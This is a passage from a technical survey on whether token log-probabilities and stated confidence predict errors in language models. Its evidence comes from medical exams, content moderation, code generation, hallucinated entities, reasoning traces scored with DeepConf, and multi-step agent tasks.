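Medical exam questions produced similar results. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave 2,522 questions from the United States licensing exam to nine models, three from OpenAI and six open-weight ones from the Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 families. Each model wrote a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and an answer again counted as correct if it matched the key.

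The probability of the answer letter had an AUROC between 0.70 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 0.87 (GPT-4o). Stated confidence had a lower AUROC for every model, between 0.51 and 0.70. The models almost never stated a confidence below 80, whether their answers were right or wrong.

The letter probabilities were also too high to take at face value. For GPT-4o, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers was 100% after rounding. Answers above it were right 98% of the time, and answers below it 66% of the time, so even an answer with a probability of 97% would fall in the doubtful group. The probability still works well here for ranking answers, because checking the 28% of answers below the threshold would catch 87% of the errors. The study describes no separate test set for the thresholds, so the figures would probably be slightly worse on new questions.

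Discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was weaker for small models on questions from mainland China than on the American exam. AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and from 0.73 to 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Content moderation decisions can only be checked against the judgments of human annotators. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, asked models whether posts broke a given rule and counted answers that matched the human label as correct. Models answered with a single digit meaning no, yes, or one of two kinds of "inconclusive", and the confidence score was the highest probability among the candidate tokens. If the answer was inconclusive, the researchers ran the prompt again and required a yes or no.

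AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across seven models on 1,680 English texts, each judged against several categories of harm, and from 0.62 to 0.85 across nine models on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.83 on text to 0.62 on video, while GPT-4o fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Each video test set contained just 45 errors, so differences of a few hundredths between models mean little. Prompting the models to reason first raised their confidence and worsened calibration, so the main results use direct answers.

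Sending low-probability cases to human reviewers did not always save money, even when the probabilities separated correct decisions from mistakes well. The researchers assumed that a human review costs 64% as much as an undetected mistake. For GPT-4o mini on text, where AUROC was 0.84, the review policy cost $138, compared with $127 for trusting every decision. For GPT-4o, the same policy cut the cost from $127 to $74. The formula understates the cost of the review policy, because it counts the saving from each caught mistake twice.

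### Code

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested three older models (GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2) on writing functions, completing single lines and repairing bugs. For most tasks, they counted code as correct if it passed all the tests that came with it, however it was written. They compared two logprob scores, the average token probability and the product of all the token probabilities.

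Neither the average token probability nor the product of the token probabilities was calibrated across tasks. When GPT-3.5 wrote functions for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the average had an ECE of 0.14 and the product had an ECE of 0.71. The model solved 72% of the exercises, so the product must have averaged around 1%. When GPT-3.5 completed single lines, the product was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.15 compared with 0.46 for the average. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests.

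How well calibrated a model appears also depends on what counts as correct. GPT-3.5's line completions passed the tests 33% of the time but matched the original line only 24% of the time, and about half of those that passed differed from the original. Of the exact matches, 7% failed because some tests gave different results between runs.

*Functional Entropy* reports newer results for five models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems. Python and Java programs counted as correct if they passed every unit test, and SQL queries if they returned the same output as a reference query. The table gives the AUROC of two logprob scores.

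| Language | Problems | Geometric mean of token probabilities | Minimum token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | 0.58–0.76 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Java | 386 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.60–0.71 |
| SQL | 270 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 |

The paper suggests that SQL's rigid syntax makes most tokens predictable whether or not the query is right, and that Java's boilerplate has a similar effect. This is a hypothesis, and the languages also differ in difficulty and number of problems.

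Stated confidence did better against logprobs here than on the medical exam, with a higher AUROC than the geometric mean in seven of the 15 model-language combinations. The advantage of token probabilities in the medical study may therefore be specific to single-letter answers.

### Open-ended answers

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models can be calibrated over the meanings of open-ended answers. But the likelihood of a particular piece of text is a weaker guide to facts. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tested likelihoods as factual evidence in 12 recent open-weight models from the Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Two raw log-likelihood scores had an ECE of 0.29 and AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63. Their Brier scores were 0.32 and 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A score that contrasts likelihoods did better, with an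 ECE of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.69.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, computed the log-probability of whole responses, including worked solutions, for models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. They used six benchmarks, each with its own check for correctness. Within a benchmark, more probable responses were usually more likely to be correct. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, this relation was strongest on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and weaker on science, medical and coding questions. It was negative on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. For post-trained models, the relation was mostly positive across the benchmarks.

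Many of these correlations come from sorting responses into ten bins and correlating the bins' averages, which removes most of the scatter. If accuracy rises linearly from 46% in the lowest bin to 64% in the highest, the correlation across bins is 1, but AUROC is only about 0.57. A near-perfect correlation across bins therefore shows that accuracy follows a regular trend, but the score may still be poor at separating right from wrong responses.

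Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relation between probability and correctness among repeated responses to the same prompt. This suggests that much of the correlation between the two on a benchmark comes from differences between questions, because a model's responses are more probable on questions that are easy for it. Response probability can help decide which questions need checking, but it is a poor basis for choosing among several answers to one question. Zenn and Geiping also found that changing the sampling settings to produce more probable responses did not reliably improve accuracy.

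### Why multiple choice flatters the method

GPT-4o appears in four of these studies, so its results can be roughly compared across tasks. The figures come from Plaut and colleagues, Bentegeac and colleagues, Bachar and colleagues, and *Functional Entropy*. The score for code is the geometric mean.

| Task | Form of answer | Share correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text moderation | One digit | About 85%, set by the researchers | 0.90 |
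| Medical exam | One letter | 89% | 0.87 |
| Video moderation | One digit | About 85%, set by the researchers | 0.85 |
| Five multiple-choice sets | One letter | 87% | 0.84 |
| Python | Program | 56% | 0.73 |
| SQL | Query | 29% | 0.65 |
| Java | Program | 57% | 0.64 |

Every task with a one-token answer ranks above every task with a longer one. Multiple choice avoids the problem of different wordings and, as Plaut and colleagues point out, guarantees exactly one right answer. In open-ended work, a low probability can mean that several answers are good or that the model has no good answer, and only the second suggests an error.

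The coding tasks were also harder for GPT-4o, so the table can't separate the effect of format from that of difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems, but the geometric mean of its token probabilities still had an AUROC of only 0.58, so high accuracy is evidently not enough to make the probability of a long answer informative.

Multiple choice also lowers AUROC, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and these lucky guesses count as low-confidence successes. Coding tasks largely avoid this problem, since a program written at random almost never passes its tests.

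### Why difficulty changes calibration

A model that is always 95% confident has an ECE of 0.05 on a test where it gets 90% right and 0.35 on one where it gets 60% right, even though only the questions differ. To stay calibrated on harder questions, its confidence would have to fall as much as its accuracy.

GPT-3.5's results on code come close to this pattern. The last column below is the share correct plus ECE. This sum equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident in every bin. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on that average.

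| Task | Share correct | ECE of average token probability | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (functions) | 72% | 0.14 | 86% |
| HumanEval (functions) | 65% | 0.23 | 88% |
| DyPyBench (single lines) | 33% | 0.46 | 79% |
| SStubs (repairs, exact match) | 20% | 0.69 | 89% |
| Defects4J (repairs) | 19% | 0.73 | 92% |

Accuracy varies by 53 points across the tasks, but implied confidence varies by only 13. Most of the fivefold difference in ECE between MBPP and Defects4J therefore reflects how often GPT-3.5 succeeded, and ECE on one coding task is a poor predictor of ECE on another. Spiess and colleagues also found that Codex was well calibrated about individual tokens of code, which it was trained to predict, so the problem comes from treating those probabilities as the chance that the code works.

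Comparisons of ECE between models have the same problem if the models differ in accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) addresses this by controlling for accuracy in several ways. In one comparison, Qwen3-32B had an ECE of 0.168 with reasoning on and 0.184 with it off, but it was also more accurate with reasoning. Under one control, the order reversed, and ECE was 0.215 with reasoning and 0.140 without. Under two others, ECE was still lower with reasoning, so the choice of control can determine which model looks better calibrated.

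Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the variation in calibration. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares seven models' results on questions in African languages with their results on English questions of matched difficulty, and its title indicates that confidence still differs. Calibration measured in English may therefore not carry over to another language, even if the questions are no harder for the model.

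### How far the link between accuracy and discrimination extends

Overconfidence on short answers recurs across these studies. More accurate models also tend to assign probabilities that better separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Plaut and colleagues found this on general questions, and Bentegeac and colleagues later found it on medical ones. Zenn and Geiping found that the link between probability and correctness strengthened with accuracy, with correlations of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones.

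On Python code the pattern reversed. The geometric mean had its lowest AUROCs for the two most accurate models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.58) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.69), and reached 0.76 for GPT-4o mini, the least accurate. Both Gemini models reason before answering by default, which can make the text that follows more predictable whether or not it is right. With only five models, the reversal could also be chance. But newer models increasingly reason before answering, so the trend that Plaut and colleagues found in models answering with a single letter may not continue in models that reason first and then write long answers.

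## What a single low-probability token says about an error

Most tokens in a long answer have a probability near 1, so any warning of an error has to come from the few that don't. A low probability means only that the model assigned most of the probability to other tokens at that position. Whether it indicates an error depends on what those other tokens were.

### Why a token can be unlikely

| Cause | Example | Does it predict an error? |
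|---|---|---|
| Several wordings | "The firm" where "The company" would do as well | No |
| Several valid plans | An agent searches for a booking by surname when the booking code would also work | No |
| A rare but correct name or number | A ship's captain with an unusual surname | No |
| Random sampling | The system picks a token at 2% although another has 95% | Only if the token carries a fact |
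| Doubt about a fact or argument | A refund of $240 where $204 was almost as probable | Yes |

Logprobs show when random sampling has chosen a token other than the most probable one. *HALT* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements from logprobs, records the chosen token's rank among the 20 most probable, because a low rank means that other tokens were more likely. Long outputs often contain such tokens. If the top token has a probability of 99% at each of 1,000 positions, sampling at temperature 1 will choose a different token about ten times, each with a probability of 1% or less. Most of these choices change only the wording, but a digit chosen this way is probably wrong.

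Entropy also rises when the model splits probability between near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's" in an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025). The paper measures the effect of a token choice directly by substituting other tokens at high-entropy positions, letting the model continue, and checking what changes. This requires extra generation for each position tested.

Rare names are harder still. From its probability alone, a correct but unusual surname can look exactly like an invented one.

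### Confident errors

An error may also contain no unlikely token. Two papers examined hallucinations (plausible but false statements) on questions the model could answer correctly. In one test of a Mistral model, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that about 20% of hallucinations had a certainty above 0.5. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of hallucinations had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. It also found many correct answers with low certainty. Since 0.5 is a low threshold, the share of errors made at 99% certainty is presumably smaller.

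Tokens that follow a mistake can have high probabilities, so *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tests the first token of a hallucinated phrase separately from the later ones. An average over the whole phrase would mix the two.

### Flagging false names and numbers

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested whether low probabilities can locate false details in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 units, from small words such as "on" to names and dates, and labelled 15% of them as hallucinated. They then had 17 open models assign probabilities to the text.

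With Llama 3 8B, the average logprob of a unit's tokens had an AUROC of only 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced catching errors against avoiding false alarms, 18% of the flagged units were false, a barely higher share than in the whole text. Entropy did no better. A score that merges alternatives with the same meaning also had an AUROC of 0.57, which suggests that synonyms weren't the main source of noise.

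Hallucination rates rose from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 36% in the last six, but the models' confidence rose too. Log-probabilities therefore gave more false alarms early in sentences and missed more errors late in them.

One weakness of this test is that the scoring models hadn't written the biographies. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used each model's probabilities for its own text. They scored only specific details, such as names, dates and citations. They judged each detail by its least likely token, because a detail may be wrong in only one token, such as the "02" in "born in 2002". The table shows the results, including the share of false details caught at a threshold that also flags 10% of the correct ones.

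| Test | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | Errors caught | AUROC, Llama 3.3 70B | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.90 | 75% | 0.81 | 50% |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.76 | 36% | 0.71 | 30% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 20% | 0.64 | 24% |

If 15% of the details in a long answer are false, as in the biographies, a flag that catches 30% of the false details and also marks 10% of the correct ones will be right about one time in three. *HalLoc* (2025) reports a similar precision for models that describe images. Flags based on log-probabilities worked well on short answers, but on longer ones they caught 94% of the hallucinated tokens with a precision of only 0.32.

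Some of the apparent failure may come from bad labels. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label the details by checking them with web search, and a human annotator agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 50. But with the same labels, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.87 on the long answers. The activations therefore contain information about the model's errors that is missing from the token probabilities.

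### Which tokens should count

Errors are concentrated in names and numbers. In the biographies, Yeh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 36% for numbers, 34% for nouns and 31% for proper nouns, compared with 12% for prepositions. An average over all tokens therefore includes many probabilities from function words and formatting, where few of the errors occur.

The best score they tested, Focus, uses this pattern. It scores only keywords, corrects each probability for how common the word is, and carries over some of the uncertainty from earlier tokens. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.78, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 18% to 38%.

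That is the clearest evidence that filtering helps, but it doesn't show that probabilities identify errors well among the remaining words. A rule that flagged every noun and number without looking at probabilities would also beat chance. Focus often flagged correct names, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". Focus also makes three changes at once, so the gain from filtering alone is unknown.

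Short answers allow a simpler filter. *The First Token Knows* (2026) skips spaces, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:", and scores only the first token with content. It takes the 100 most probable tokens there, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

where $H$ is their entropy. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

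By the same reasoning, in an agent's tool call such as `cancel_booking(id="QX7402")`, the tokens that choose the tool and spell out its arguments should be more informative than the brackets and quotation marks, which the format dictates. A booking code that already appears in the conversation should also be easy to predict, so a low probability on it is more suspicious than a low probability on a surname recalled from training. But a model can copy the wrong code just as confidently as the right one. The filtering experiments used biographies and short answers, so applying their findings to tool calls is an extrapolation.

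### Forking tokens

In written reasoning, many uncertain tokens occur where the reasoning could go in different directions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at more than a million token positions while Qwen3-8B solved competition mathematics problems. Entropy was below 0.01, which is near certainty, at just over half of the positions. At the 20% with the highest entropy, it was above 0.672, close to the 0.693 of a fair coin toss.

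The researchers call the tokens in this top 20% "forking tokens". Those with the highest average entropy include "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which open a new line of argument or connect two steps. Word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions have the lowest average entropy.

Uncertainty at forking tokens appears to be useful. Lowering the temperature only at these tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others. When trained on forking tokens alone, Qwen3-8B did about as well as when trained on all tokens, and Qwen3-32B scored 11 points higher on the AIME 2025 competition. A score that treats every forking token as a warning would therefore penalise a normal part of good reasoning.

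*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions. In both, confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in both, so a single dip gives almost no evidence of an error. The number of dips is also a weak signal, because incorrect solutions had only slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on one test and 7.7 against 6.9 on another.

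Agents show a similar pattern. In *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026), 79% of the steps where an agent made a critical decision, such as switching from scanning to verification, had higher entropy than the average for their trajectory.

Forks can also occur inside calculations. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that its most common forking tokens were variables, operators and digits, and that 83% of forks came during or just after a key reasoning step. This is consistent with the low averages for mathematical tokens if most digits are predictable and a few are decisions. A list of important words wouldn't capture this difference, because whether a digit is a decision depends on where it appears.

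### Deep Think with Confidence

*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) observes that uncertain tokens tend to cluster in narrow stretches of a reasoning trace. A confidence score can therefore be used to find uncertain stretches instead of single uncertain tokens. The best-known method of this kind is DeepConf, from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It improves on majority voting, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the most common answer is chosen.

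DeepConf's token confidence depends on the $k$ most probable tokens at a position:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln P_i(j)$$

Higher values of $C_i$ mean more confidence, which can seem backwards. If one token has nearly all the probability and 19 others have one in a million each, $C_i$ is about 13. If 20 tokens have 5% each, it is about 3. $C_i$ doesn't depend on which token the system chose, so randomly picking an unlikely token doesn't lower the score at that position.

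The method averages $C_i$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and a trace's score is its lowest window average. The version that saves computing works as follows:

1. Generate 16 complete traces and score them.
2. Set a threshold that keeps the most confident 10% of them, or 90% in a cautious variant.
3. Generate more traces, and stop each one as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
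4. Let the surviving traces vote, weighted by confidence.
5. Finish when one answer has 95% of the weight, or after 512 traces.

On AIME 2025, the 10% variant cut GPT-OSS-120B's token use by 85% and reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for majority voting. Much of the saving comes from step 5, which could also work with ordinary voting. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping weak traces saved 30% of the tokens, and also finishing at consensus raised the saving to 67%.

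Another version completes all 512 traces and then filters them. This table compares ways of choosing the top 10% of them, averaged over 23 combinations of model and test.

| Score used to choose traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote of all 512) | 83.0% |
| First 10% of the trace | 81.9% |
| Mean of the whole trace | 83.9% |
| Lowest window, 512 tokens | 83.5% |
| Lowest window, 1,024 tokens | 84.0% |
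| Lowest window, 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Last 10% of the trace | 84.6% |

Scoring a trace by its lowest-confidence window beats scoring it by its mean confidence by only half a point, and only when the windows are long. Shorter windows do worse, which counts against relying on the single least likely token. The paper's best-known result, 99.9% on AIME 2025, came from scoring each trace on its last 2,048 tokens, while the lowest-confidence window reached 98.0%.

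Results for individual tests vary far more than these averages. On HMMT 2025, filtering by the lowest window raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, and filtering by the mean raised it to 84.3%. On AIME 2025, filtering by the lowest window lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 82.6% to 77.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to models that are confident in a wrong answer. HMMT 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and repeated sampling from the same traces doesn't test the method on new problems.

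### Retests and the effect of length

Two 2026 studies retested these scores on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller model. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used 128 traces per question. Keeping only the 10% of traces whose least confident stretches scored highest lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 92.0% on grade-school mathematics and from 81.7% to 73.3% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Keeping 90% barely changed accuracy. They point out that 10% of 128 leaves only about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the original experiments. They also found that confidence near the end of a trace best distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones.

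Mallappa tested whether the lowest window measures anything besides trace length, using 16 traces for each of 500 problems and computing AUROC between right and wrong traces for the same problem. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of trace length and used only the residuals.

| Score | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
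| Shorter trace ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After controlling for trace length, the lowest-confidence window predicted errors no better than chance. A longer trace has more windows, and so more chances of a low one. Confidence also drifts slowly along a trace, so the average over a 2,048-token window drifts with it. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging that many values would almost cancel the variation. On MATH500, extending the measured part of a trace from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the minimum window confidence by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which destroys the drift, the minimum fell by only 0.15.

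The MATH500 figures are based on only 31 problems with both right and wrong answers. Three quarters of the GSM8K traces were shorter than one window, so their minimum over windows is the same as their mean. DeepConf measured its gains on larger models and harder problems, so this retest doesn't refute them.

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) offers some evidence that trace length does not fully explain the gains from its confidence-based method. For each question, it split 512 traces into shorter and longer halves and applied the method to each. The method beat majority voting by 4.2 points in both halves for a DeepSeek model, and by 3.3 and 5.0 points for Gemma 3. Lengths still vary within each half, so the split reduces the effect of length but does not remove it.

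Other scores also depend on length or token counts. *TokUR* (2025) found that length alone was a competitive signal of wrong reasoning, and that dividing the log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that multiplies the probabilities of the tokens most relevant to the answer. Calibration generally improved when all those probabilities were replaced with one constant, which makes confidence depend only on the number of relevant tokens. With a constant of 0.9, for example, five relevant tokens give a confidence of 59% and fifteen give 21%.

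### When the minimum beats the mean

The minimum token probability makes most sense as an error signal for short outputs in which one wrong token ruins the result and harmless unlikely tokens are rare. Code comes close to this, since a single wrong token can make a program fail its tests. But longer programs tend to have lower minimums and may also be harder to get right, so the minimum could partly reflect length.

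In long outputs harmless dips take over. If each token has a chance $q$ of being very unlikely for an innocent reason, and these events are independent, the chance of at least one in $m$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

If $q$ is 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. At 5,000 tokens, the minimum token probability can therefore hardly separate good outputs from bad ones.

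Harmless low-probability tokens can distort the mean mainly in short answers. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) notes that one unusual word in a short answer can lower the whole score.

Scoring long reasoning by its least confident stretch of tokens is worthwhile only if the score still separates correct outputs from incorrect ones of similar length. Otherwise, counting tokens is simpler and needs no logprobs. For web agents, averaging confidence over the whole trace may be enough. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best DeepConf variant on the WebArena-Lite benchmark used this average and solved 43.8% of tasks, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

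## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole task

An agent that needs ten steps to finish a task may correctly give each step a 90% probability of success, meaning that each step succeeds in 90% of runs. If a single failed step ruins the task, the task's chance of success can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how the failures are distributed across runs.

| How failures fall across runs | Runs in which any given step succeeds | Runs in which the task succeeds |
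|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90% | 35% |
| All in the same tenth of runs | 90% | 90% |
| Exactly one in every run | 90% | 0% |

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 0.9 probability of success. The average run has one failed step, whether or not the failures are related. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives a $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ chance that every step succeeds, but this assumes that failures are independent. We can't check that assumption from the step confidences, because they would be 0.9 either way.

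### Two definitions of calibration

Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for trajectories. For steps the usual definition applies: of the steps given a confidence of 90%, about 90% succeed. For the trajectory, let $Y$ be 1 if the whole task succeeds, and let $\hat{R}(h_t)$ be an estimate of the chance of that, made after step $t$ from the history so far. The estimate is calibrated if

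$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r) = r$$

at every step $t$ separately, among the runs that get that far. A forecast that is too low at step 1 and too high at step 20 fails this test, even if the two errors cancel on average.

To show that the first property doesn't imply the second, they use two steps and a fair coin. In one agent, both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. In another, step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails. A confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for every step of both agents, and the product is 25% for both. The first agent completes the task half the time and the second never does. For any two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

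$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes (0.5 each for the coin). The product is therefore exact only when $\rho = 0$.

The counterexample relies on judging each step by its own local goal. If a step instead counted as successful only when the task could still succeed after it, step 1 of the second agent would always fail, because step 2 always fails when step 1 meets its local goal. A confidence of 50% in step 1 would then no longer be calibrated. But nobody can observe this label during a run, and estimating it brings back the original problem of predicting whether the whole task will succeed.

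### How wrong the product can be

Let $p_k$ be the ordinary success rate of step $k$, and $q_k$ its success rate in runs with no earlier failure. Multiplying the $q_k$ gives the true chance $R$ of a run without failures. Multiplying the $p_k$ gives an approximation, and Lin and colleagues prove that its error is at most the sum of the differences:

$$\Bigl|R - \prod_{k=1}^{T} p_k\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_{k=2}^{T} |q_k - p_k|$$

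When all failures fall in the same tenth of runs, every step after a successful first step succeeds, so $q_k$ is 1 for the last nine steps. The bound is 0.9 and the actual error is 0.55. When every run has exactly one failure, the bound is 1.93, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. In long tasks, even a weak correlation can make the bound useless. With 20 steps at 90%, a correlation of about 0.13 between each step's success and success on all earlier steps is enough.

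Using an agent's own confidences in place of its actual success rates adds a second error, since the two may not match. The two errors can partly offset each other, because overconfidence makes the product too high and failures that cluster in the same runs make it too low. Lin and colleagues measured both errors with Qwen2.5-32B, which answered arithmetic word problems in chains of four within one conversation. The product of its stated confidences averaged 0.84, the product of its actual success rates was 0.37, and it got all four problems right in 42% of chains. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.47, while ignoring dependence lowered it by only 0.05.

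Those problems were unrelated, so there was little to make failures cluster. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects by text commands, each step builds on earlier ones. The researchers counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the shortest remaining route to the goal, as computed by an expert planner. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs had no wrong step by then. Over 50 steps, the product was 14%, but 27% of runs had no wrong step.

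Part of this clustering occurs because some games are harder than others. The correlation between a step's success and an error-free record was 0.079 across all runs, but only 0.035 among repeated runs of the same game. It rose to 0.395 under a stricter label that required each step to make progress. A measurement of dependence is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of a correct step. Lin and colleagues suggest fitting a calibrator directly to whole trajectories when enough labelled runs exist. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* does this using features of the log-probabilities from every step.

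### Mistakes carried forward

Failures also cluster because an agent reads its own earlier output, and past errors in the context make new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. Keeping only the most recent turns let Gemma 3 12B run longer without failing, but this remedy works only if later steps don't need the older turns. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem, and the extra text filled the context sooner.

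*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that larger models still have this effect, but that reasoning before each answer removes it. The difficulty of each step also matters. The model lost accuracy on a running sum that required a lookup and a two-digit addition every turn, but stayed accurate on a counter that it wrote out and raised by one.

Log-probabilities can miss an agent's mistake once it is part of the history. Suppose a customer-service agent opens the booking of a different passenger with the same surname. It may then read the fare, apply the refund rule and fill in the form with high probability on every token, because these steps follow correctly from the wrong record. Any low log-probability that could have signaled the mistake would have appeared when the agent chose the passenger.

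### Failures outside the model

Some failures come from the agent's data and tools, and the model's probabilities don't measure them. A price database may be out of date, a search may return the wrong page, or a payment service may report success when the payment failed. If the agent copies an outdated price of $240 with a probability of 99%, that figure measures how likely the model was to write the price, not whether the price is current.

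Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, make this explicit by splitting the uncertainty of a run into parts:

$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{i}\bigl[\,U(\text{action}_i) + U(\text{observation}_i)\,\bigr]$$

The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of each action and observation, given what came before. The agent's logprobs cover only the actions. Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate the probabilities of the observations on τ²-bench, where a second language model plays the customer. Its probabilities for the customer's messages differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them. Even accurate probabilities would measure how predictable an observation is, not whether it is true, so a false database entry could still receive a high probability.

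This source of failure can be larger than the model's own errors. Lin and colleagues cite a study of safety-critical systems in which several failures were due more to stale data, unclear handovers to people and coordination delays than to model error.

### Recovery and repetition

The ten-step calculation applies only if a failed step is final, but agents can often retry. If an agent notices each failure and retries the step once with the same 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and all ten independent steps succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%.

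Agents can also act to reduce their uncertainty. Oh and colleagues describe a flight-booking agent that starts with an ambiguous request and asks about dates, budget and stopovers. Its early uncertainty was justified, and the questions resolved it. A sum or average over steps still includes that early uncertainty, which makes the run look less likely to succeed. On τ²-bench, the average uncertainty of the agents' actions barely separated successful runs from failed ones, and in the telecom tasks uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

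Agents often recover from a mistake too late to finish the task. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B made its first wrong step about a third of the way through a run, and Llama 3.1 8B about a fifth of the way through. Both stated a confidence of about 0.85 in that step. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, yet only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the mistake, since each run was limited to 50 steps. Difficulty probably also explains some of the failures, because agents make more mistakes in harder games and would have failed them more often anyway.

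Runs can also fail without any wrong step. Of Qwen's 512 runs, about 249 failed, and the published rates imply that in about 68 of those the agent never moved further from the goal. Some of these agents may have been repeating themselves, which counts as correct under the researchers' lenient label.

Repetition should also raise an agent's probabilities. An agent that keeps sending the same failed search already has that search in its context, where the model can easily copy it. If an agent takes three useful steps with a geometric mean token probability of 0.80, then 17 repeated steps of the same length at 0.99, the geometric mean for the whole run is 0.96. The stuck agent therefore scores higher than one that stopped after the three useful steps. The effect of repetition here is an inference from how models copy text, and direct measurements of log-probabilities in loops are hard to find.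 The closest evidence Lin and colleagues describe comes from agents that navigate using camera images, where the pattern of uncertainty over time was a better early warning of oscillation and stagnation than its level at any one step.

### Methods that carry uncertainty from step to step

Two methods try to improve on a plain average of step scores. The simpler is SAUP, short for situation awareness uncertainty propagation. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, score each step by the mean logprob of the tokens in its thought and action, then combine the $N$ steps as a weighted root mean square:

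$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_i U_i)^2}$$

Squaring makes one very uncertain step count for more than it would in an ordinary mean. The weight $W_i$ is meant to be high when the agent has gone off course. To set it, a small language model measures how far the run has strayed from the question and how poorly the latest observation fits the action. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of measurements, then estimates whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course. Training this model requires hand-labelled examples.

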